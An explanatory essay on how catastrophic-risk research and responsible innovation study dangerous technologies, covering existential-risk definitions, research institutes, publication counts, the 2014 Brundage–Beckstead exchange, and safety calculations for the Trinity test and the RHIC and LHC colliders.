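# How catastrophic risk from advanced AI is studied and framed within responsible innovation

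## Two fields that study dangerous technologies

Catastrophic risk research and responsible innovation are academic fields that study technologies capable of great harm. Catastrophic risk researchers start from the worst outcomes, such as a nuclear war that causes worldwide famine or an AI system that escapes human control, and work back to the causes. Scholars of responsible innovation start from research under way in laboratories and companies, and ask who should steer it, towards what ends and when. Both fields now study advanced AI. In 2014, though, the two groups barely knew each other's work, and social scientists who studied new technologies tended to treat the idea of human extinction from AI as a recurring story to be explained sociologically.

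### What the terms mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential risks* for risks that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, call this perhaps the most canonical definition. Because it includes lost potential, it also covers a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovered, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even if billions of people went on living.

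A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The term came into wide use in 2008 through *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Their definition required only the potential for "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. The definition gives no number of deaths, so each study has to choose its own threshold, and readers need to know those thresholds to compare estimates.

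One of Bostrom's reasons for building the 2002 definition around potential was total utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds 10¹³ stars and that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ people, for a total of about 10²³ people per century. On these assumptions, almost all of the loss from extinction would be the lives that would otherwise have come later, and a tiny cut in its probability would outweigh nearly any ordinary benefit. Bostrom therefore proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

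The other influence was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. This influence is clear in how Bostrom classified existential catastrophes. A "bang" is sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", people survive but never become the much-enhanced successors he calls posthuman. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually changes until the things people value have almost disappeared.

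*Democratising Risk* objects that a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. However, much of the practical work seems justified without huge estimates of future value. Jehn and colleagues cite studies by Seth Baum, one of the field's most published authors, which concluded that the near-term future alone justifies most measures against global catastrophe, while some also depend on counting the distant future.

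### From the atomic scientists to the institutes

After the Second World War, scientists began to worry seriously that humanity could cause its own extinction. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, which its editors set closer to midnight when they judged the danger to be greater. Radioactive fallout was the main fear. The geneticist Hermann Muller had discovered that radiation causes mutations, and in 1955 he joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others in a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists on arms and world affairs that began in 1957 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

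In the early 1980s, scientists studying nuclear war turned their attention from fallout to smoke. Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight, and atmospheric scientists saw that soot from burning cities might have a similar effect. Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of this "nuclear winter" in *Science*. Sagan publicised the idea before the paper appeared, in an October 1983 magazine cover story that raised the possibility of human extinction. Beard and Torres think the campaign was influential, and cite Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 remark to Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

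Work on nuclear winter also gave later researchers a pattern to follow. A war starts firestorms, the firestorms put soot into the stratosphere, the soot dims the sun, harvests fail and people starve. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach". The researcher names a cause, traces the steps from it to the catastrophe, and looks for a step to block. Beard and Torres point out that this works only when fairly few causal paths lead to disaster and those paths are simple enough to model. A conflict made worse by a drought and a failing electricity grid is harder to study this way.

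By the early 2000s scientists had added AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments to the list. The cosmologist Martin Rees reviewed them in *Our Final Century* (2003) and gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres consider the figure of little scientific value, although it drew public attention to the subject. They date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper because he treated all these hazards as a single class whose shared features make ordinary risk management ineffective.

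Beard and Torres divide what followed into three overlapping waves. Transhumanist hopes motivated the earliest work. After 2009, money and recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement also brought longtermism, the ethical view that the long-term future deserves great weight. More recently, researchers have borrowed from disaster studies and environmental science to study how global systems fail together, and they take less interest in the ethics of the far future.

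Much of this work took place at two English universities. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, but it lasted nineteen. Its researchers helped start several other subjects, including AI governance. In its closing statement, the institute described growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. The Oxford Times reported that Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Both accounts come from the institute's side.

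By contrast, Cambridge has expanded its work in this field. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there in 2012. In 2025 the centre opened a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience, which the centre (2024) had described in a job notice as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, according to Toni Feder (2026) in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*. They graduated in July 2026 and are moving into fields including finance, the civil service and think tanks. According to the University of Cambridge's description, the course covers the causes of global risk and the realities of policymaking, and includes training in the "pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in the field's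 own research. On 9 September 2026 the university opened applications for a doctorate, whose first students start in October 2027.

Centres of this breadth are still rare. Feder names the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative as examples, but notes that most centres concentrate on a single danger, such as climate change or nuclear war. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Chicago laboratory, says it makes sense to study several dangers together because worries about AI are generally about AI plus something else, such as nuclear command, infrastructure or disinformation.

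### The literature in numbers

Jehn and colleagues were the first to systematically count the field's publications. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. They gave less weight to references that were cited often across the collection, so that a shared citation to a famous paper would not make unrelated documents look similar. They dropped documents with little or no overlap in references, very small clusters, and clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant, such as those where "existential risk" referred to a person's illness. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

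One cluster holds the foundational texts. The others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and global resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. AI is the largest hazard topic, closely followed by climate change. Nuclear war, which first prompted this research, has no cluster of its own. The field's output grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

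A narrow group of people writes this literature. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of publications, and about 75% of authors are male. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. The gender imbalance is greatest in the food security cluster, where around 85% of authors are male, and smallest in the pandemic and biotechnology clusters, which are closest to parity.

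These figures cover only work that uses the field's vocabulary, so they miss much of the research that bears on global catastrophe. For example, they leave out a climate scientist who models crop failure without writing "global catastrophic risk". Both search phrases are English, which may inflate the American and British share. The team used a computer program to infer gender from first names, and the yearly counts still include some false positives. Even so, the field is probably small, fast-growing and rather concentrated.

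The count also suggests that the field had engaged little with how to steer innovation. Within the governance cluster, Jehn and colleagues found only "a small number of documents" on innovation and existential risk. One proposed combining Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast with citizens' assemblies, which is close to what scholars of responsible innovation had recommended for years.

### Responsible innovation

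Responsible innovation is an approach to steering research while it is under way, with attention to its purposes and the people it affects. It grew partly out of technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects to inform lawmakers and the public. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. In the 1990s funders also began to pay for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of science, usually in projects that ran alongside the laboratory work and had little influence on it.

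In *An unfinished journey?*, Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) trace the European Union's version to the years around 2000, when mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry and the fight over genetically modified food had shaken public trust in scientific advice. The European Commission wanted citizens more involved, partly for democratic reasons and partly because it feared that a distrustful public would reject new technologies that it thought European competitiveness depended on. Nanotechnology became the testing ground, and the Commission's code of conduct for research in that field contained a contested principle that researchers should remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations.

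On 16 May 2011 the Commission held a two-day workshop in Brussels on "responsible research and innovation". Few if any of the delegates had heard the phrase, and the official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it. The same year René von Schomberg, who worked at the Commission, circulated a definition of it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other people in society become "mutually responsive to each other", aiming for innovation that is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. This went further than assessing risks, because von Schomberg and like-minded officials wanted the public to have a say in what research was for.

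The Commission then made responsible research and innovation a theme running through Horizon 2020, its research funding programme from 2014. In practice the idea became six "keys" (public engagement, gender, ethics, science education, open access and governance), later reduced to five because officials found governance too hard to implement. Owen and his two co-authors explain that the keys matched headings in an existing work programme and so gave its staff some continuity. The Commission chose "improved business as usual" from four policy options. Owen and his co-authors had helped to shape the original idea, so their disappointment is not neutral, but their explanation of where the keys came from is specific and plausible.

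The field puts such weight on timing because of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, money, habits and whole industries depend on the technology, and it is hard to change. A government in 1905 could have altered the motor car with a few rules but had little idea of smog or suburban sprawl. By 1970 governments understood both, but their cities were built around roads. Sundaram (2023) observes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that this is almost perverse, since technologies are easiest to govern when people know least about them.

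The standard framework of responsible innovation is an attempt to work within the Collingridge dilemma. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten developed it partly through a British geoengineering project and published it in 2013. A year later, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) adopted it as policy. The framework has four dimensions, which the EPSRC calls "anticipate, reflect, engage, act".

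- Anticipation means describing the effects that research might have, intended or not, without trying to predict which will occur. The robot team would work through what happens to seasonal workers and small farms if the machine succeeds, and what happens if it works only on the largest farms.
- Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own purposes, assumptions and areas of ignorance. The team would ask why it set out to replace pickers when it could have tried to make picking less exhausting.
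- Inclusion means opening those questions to other people. Pickers and growers would discuss the design while the team could still change it cheaply.
- Responsiveness means letting the answers alter the research. Having heard the pickers, the team might build a machine that carries the crates and leaves the picking to people.

Doing these four things does not remove the dilemma. Wider discussion may reveal some effects sooner, and a habit of changing course may keep later corrections manageable, but a team can do all four well and still miss the most important effect. EPSRC also does not prescribe how researchers should do them. It accepts in its guidance, last updated in January 2026, that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted", and the guidance contains no separate procedure for research that might cause a catastrophe.

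There is little evidence that the framework changes what researchers do. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project that surveyed and interviewed EPSRC-funded researchers and doctoral students, began from the observation that little empirical work had examined whether training in responsible innovation alters design practices. University guidance suggests one way the dimensions can become less effective. The University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA* lists ethics review and a "research risk profiler" under anticipation, and equality and diversity under reflection. These are useful, but universities have other reasons to do them, and the pattern resembles the Commission's keys.

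### The Brundage–Beckstead conversation

In April 2014 Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, called Miles Brundage to find out whether responsible innovation could help people worried about global catastrophe. Brundage, who later studied the misuse and release of AI models, was then a doctoral student at Arizona State University under David Guston, a leading scholar of responsible innovation. He had read most of the institute's work on the future of AI and had attended a workshop there. Few people at the time knew both literatures. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014) records several contrasts between them.

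The most obvious difference was time horizon. The Oxford institute often looked twenty or more years ahead, while scholars of responsible innovation kept to current issues and the near future. Brundage attributed this partly to a disagreement about whether anyone can usefully think that far ahead.

The fields also differed in their unit of analysis. Researchers at Oxford studied what a few kinds of technology might do to the world, while scholars of responsible innovation studied how to bring social and ethical concerns into the research process, whether or not the research threatened anyone's survival. These scholars also examined particular technologies, but mostly to learn how to govern research in general.

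Brundage also said that a lot of technology assessment looks at median cases, whereas existential risk is about worst cases. If a technology has a 99% chance of bringing modest benefits and a 1% chance of killing everyone, its median outcome is a modest benefit, and an assessor who studies only that outcome will miss the disaster. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, part of a report by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) granted that the risks of new technologies had historically been small compared with the benefits, but argued that policymakers must still take account of improbable events that could end humanity.

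Finally, the two fields differed in how they approached an uncertain future. The Oxford researchers analysed specific technologies that did not yet exist and made recommendations about them. Scholars of responsible innovation preferred anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to respond to several plausible futures instead of predicting one. They believed that forecasts had mostly failed, so institutions that could adapt were more useful than a detailed forecast that might be wrong.

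Both positions have a weakness. A country can adapt by withdrawing a harmful pesticide after birds start dying, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone. People have to prepare for such a mistake beforehand, which requires some idea of what might happen. But a detailed forecast of a technology that hasn't been built yet can be wrong in every particular, and preparations based on it may then be useless. Brundage took a middle view, suggesting that general frameworks might help reduce catastrophic risks from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, mainly by pointing people to good questions, but might not be enough over a longer period.

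Brundage wrote that people in responsible innovation and neighbouring fields were "not very interested" in existential risk from AI or in an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI systems). They did write about AI, including whether machines could be moral agents and what human-level intelligence might imply. But social scientists generally found apocalyptic visions implausible and studied them like any other belief, asking who held them and why.

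Brundage offered two explanations, ignorance and induction. Brundage guessed that most scholars in the area had either never heard of the Oxford institute or lumped it together with other long-range futurology. They also knew that technological forecasts had a poor record and that fears of apocalypse kept recurring. Many took the earlier debate over molecular nanotechnology as a warning against dwelling on the distant future, and preferred to study what laboratories were doing or would soon do.

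The inductive argument is reasonable, since a long run of false alarms is a good reason to doubt the next one. But a poor forecasting record also counts against confident forecasts that nothing terrible will happen, and anyone looking back on the past must have survived it. The record therefore supports uncertainty about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is implausible. The field's preference for studying what laboratories are doing now also means that responsible innovation covers very powerful AI once laboratories set out to build it, though few can have had this in mind in 2014.

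It is hard to judge how well the conversation represents the field, because the source is one person's notes of a call with one doctoral student, and Brundage admitted that he did not know all of the overlapping disciplines well. The two fields have also had some contact. The Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, interviewed Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, another scholar of responsible innovation, about how to balance the near-term and long-term risks of AI.

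Brundage had also noticed that no existing framework in either field could handle very small, unorganised groups with the means to threaten humanity. A research council can set expectations for the scientists it funds, but it has no such influence over a person working alone. Lalitha Sundaram, a catastrophic risk scholar who has taken up ideas from responsible innovation, later studied do-it-yourself biologists, who work outside universities and companies and seemed to fit this description. In interviews, Sundaram found laboratories that screened new members, required people to work in pairs or groups, and made a code of ethics a condition of membership. Sundaram accepts that some do-it-yourself biologists work entirely alone, so a laboratory's rules do not apply to them.

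## Calculating whether an experiment could destroy the world

Physicists have used calculations to argue that an experiment would not destroy the world, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. They were almost certainly right about the physics both times, and the experiments went ahead. People still argue about how much confidence a calculation can give when the stakes are this high, and about who gets to decide whether that confidence is enough.

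### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. They did calculations that satisfied them before the first test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the answer a year after the test, in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946.

The danger would come from nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, and if that energy made nuclei in the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread. But hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass it to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can therefore spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away.

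The three physicists compared these two rates over a range of temperatures. When they were unsure of a value, they chose one likely to overstate the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed an effective target area of two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), although experiments with neutrons and alpha particles on nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

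They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. This factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. That margin is thin, but the calculation already used the exaggerated reaction rate, and only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In that much air, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping radiation, which would damp the reaction further.

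The calculation covered only a simple advancing front of burning air, and the report acknowledged a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It also said that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

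They gave no probability of catastrophe, but one appeared in print in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that Compton reportedly would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for such a figure in the report and asked Hans Bethe, a leading Los Alamos theorist. Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

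Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that it was probably accurate. If so, Compton was willing to accept a risk of around three in a million of killing everyone. Yet Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes to Compton the remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Everyone who weighed the danger worked inside a secret wartime project, and the public did not know about the possible danger.

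### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999, readers of *Scientific American* asked whether a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016), describes how Wilczek then mentioned another possibility, strangelets, and compared them to "ice-9", the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the oceans. Reporters began calling, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review.

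A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, a kind of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how it might eventually absorb the whole Earth, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

A collision could destroy the world this way only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) could last, the stable kind were negatively charged, and a collision could make one. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the four Brookhaven reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, thought each of these unlikely. In particular, a collision is unlikely to make a strangelet because strangelets are fragile and the collisions are extremely hot. The later safety review for the Large Hadron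 Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, compared making a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace.

The Brookhaven group also had an argument from nature. Cosmic rays, some of them heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for billions of years, with no atmosphere to stop them. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago. Jaffe and colleagues used this to calculate an upper limit on the danger:

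1. They estimated that about 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon at RHIC's energy.
2. Most strangelets made there would move fast and break up in the lunar soil, so they divided by a million, which left 2 × 10¹⁶ effective trials.
3. None of these destroyed the Moon, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision is probably below about one in 2 × 10¹⁶.
4. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of disaster over that time is below about 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

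The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Iron collisions at lower energies are far more common, and if they count as a fair test, the limit falls to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But RHIC collides gold, which is rare in cosmic rays. If only collisions of very heavy nuclei at RHIC's full energy count, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

Dar and colleagues found a further gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light and probably breaks apart. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. From the observed rate of supernovae, they derived an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk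 over ten years. The Brookhaven reviewers acknowledge that this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might live long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before any star could form around it.

The main worry about the LHC was black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the machine could make microscopic ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that process directly. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays have already produced as many equivalent collisions on Earth as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. Earth's survival is not enough to show that the LHC is safe, because a stable black hole with no electric charge could pass straight through the planet if a fast-moving cosmic ray made it, whereas one from the LHC might be slow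 enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Their argument depends on the distance at which extra dimensions would start to affect gravity. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Searches at the LHC have since found no microscopic black holes, according to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024).

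### What risk would have been acceptable?

In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven group put an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this did not follow from their limit, which allowed a one in 500 million chance of disaster each year and therefore a high probability of disaster over 500 million years. After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven group tightened its limit tenfold, removed the reassuring words and said it was not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable.

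Kent's main complaint was that the question of how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead seemed "never to have been seriously examined". Kent proposed translating each limit on the probability of catastrophe into expected deaths by multiplying it by the number of people alive, then about six billion. The table does this for the limits in the revised Brookhaven review and in the paper by Dar and colleagues.

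| Evidence behind the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, very heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
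| Supernovae, destruction over up to a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Most people think risking many lives is at least as bad as losing the expected number of lives for certain, so a risk at that limit, with 120 expected deaths, should be unacceptable too. Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most about a one in a million chance per year of serious harm to a small group. The same standard for the whole human population would require a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent arrived at 10⁻²² by also counting future generations, on the rough assumption that ten billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years.

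Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His objection has some merit, because the figures in the table are upper limits and the true risk could be far lower. Kent agrees that it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But Kent was answering the claim that the limits were reassuring on their own, without help from theory. A limit is reassuring on its own only if people would accept a risk that high, and most of these limits are too high for that. The case for RHIC therefore had to rest mainly on the theory of strange matter, as it does in the revised review.

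Other objections concern the standard itself. Some physicists and administrators favoured an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that one danger does not justify adding another, avoidable one. He accepted that new physics might one day save many lives and that this could justify a small risk. However, nobody had made that argument for RHIC, whose defenders had instead said that the risk was negligible.

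The choice of reviewers probably helps explain why the question got so little attention. All four members of the Brookhaven panel were physicists, and Johnson cites Judge Richard Posner's observation that each either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for their own theoretical work. Three CERN scientists wrote the supernova paper while CERN was planning a similar experiment. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 LHC review, and four of its five authors belonged to the laboratory's own theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the black hole study the review relied on.

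Only specialists can check physics of this kind, and having an interest in the result does not make their calculations wrong. But physicists have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, and these reviews included neither specialists in risk analysis nor members of the public. In the terms of responsible innovation, the laboratories did a great deal of anticipation but almost no inclusion. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

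Outside checks were also weak. Johnson explains that the US Department of Energy, which runs Brookhaven, regulates the safety of its own research, and that American courts can easily decline to hear challenges to it. By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and begun colliding uranium without a new safety assessment. Johnson would let courts review such decisions. Judges are used to asking whether an expert has a conflict of interest and whether anyone has tested the expert's reasoning, even if they probably couldn't settle a dispute about particle physics.

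### Nobody observes a destroyed planet

Arguments from survival have another weakness. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that the Earth's long survival does not show that planets are rarely destroyed. Even if nearly all planets were destroyed young, anyone wondering how often this happens would be living on one that survived. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. According to *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the same bias limits what scientists can infer from Earth's past about how often catastrophes strike habitable planets.

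The effect matters most for a third collider scenario, vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a more stable state that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The Brookhaven review put the chance of RHIC doing this below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened close enough that a bubble from any of them would have reached the Earth by now. But if one of them had made a bubble, nobody would be alive to observe the result. The Moon argument is less affected by this problem, since people on Earth could probably have seen a Moon made of strange matter.

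Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias in two ways. For strangelets and black holes, they used objects whose destruction would have left observers on Earth alive, such as the other planets and very old stars. This does not work for vacuum decay, because nobody can see a bubble coming at the speed of light, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead.

If regions of space are wiped out at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, almost all surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would have lasted long enough to produce later ones. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years, which means no more than about one such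 catastrophe per billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven review's figure that nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, and calculated an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputed both steps. Kent argued that an asteroid or a strangelet cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so we cannot use a planet's formation date to infer how common such disasters are. This is correct, but it weakens the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper less, because that version relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. A vacuum bubble would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets yet.

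Kent's objection to the second step is harder to answer. He wrote that, on cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review shows only that accelerators are ten times less dangerous than nature. He added that Tegmark and Bostrom had not shown that the probability of those assumptions being true was much smaller than 10⁻¹².

### When the safety argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a figure does not account for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how to include it.

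Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What everyone wants to know is P(X), the probability of catastrophe overall. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and never both, so the two probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

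The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In a hypothetical example, a report calculates that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand.

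- **Sound argument:** 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
- **Flawed argument:** 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. A better calculation within the same argument would hardly change the total, which would still be one in a million if the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. The supernova argument for RHIC has around 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error in at least one of them.

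Their most telling example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers were capable physicists who knew that mistakes could kill, but they expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the result in the example depends on it. If a flawed argument meant a one in a million risk of catastrophe instead of one in a thousand, the second term would be 10⁻⁹, about the same as the first, and the total would be only two in a billion.

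One way to estimate P(X|not A) is to ask how likely a well-informed person would think X was after learning that the safety argument had failed, but not how. The answer depends on what other reasons for safety remain. If the Moon argument failed, strange matter could still cause a disaster only if it were stable, long-lived in small lumps, negatively charged and possible to make in a collider. The long record of harmless accelerators is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because of the selection effect.

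The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. Retraction rates cover serious errors of every kind, and most errors in a safety argument would not mean that the experiment was deadly. Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC ran for five years on a safety case that ignored observation selection, but when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, they found that the risk was still tiny. Under this broad definition, flaws are common but catastrophe given a flaw is very unlikely. Counting only errors that hide a real danger would make flaws rarer and catastrophe given a flaw much more likely. Combining a broad estimate of how often arguments fail with a narrow estimate of what follows would therefore exaggerate the risk. The one in a million in the example may be much too high for a real collider, but 10⁻⁴⁰ still seems hard to justify.

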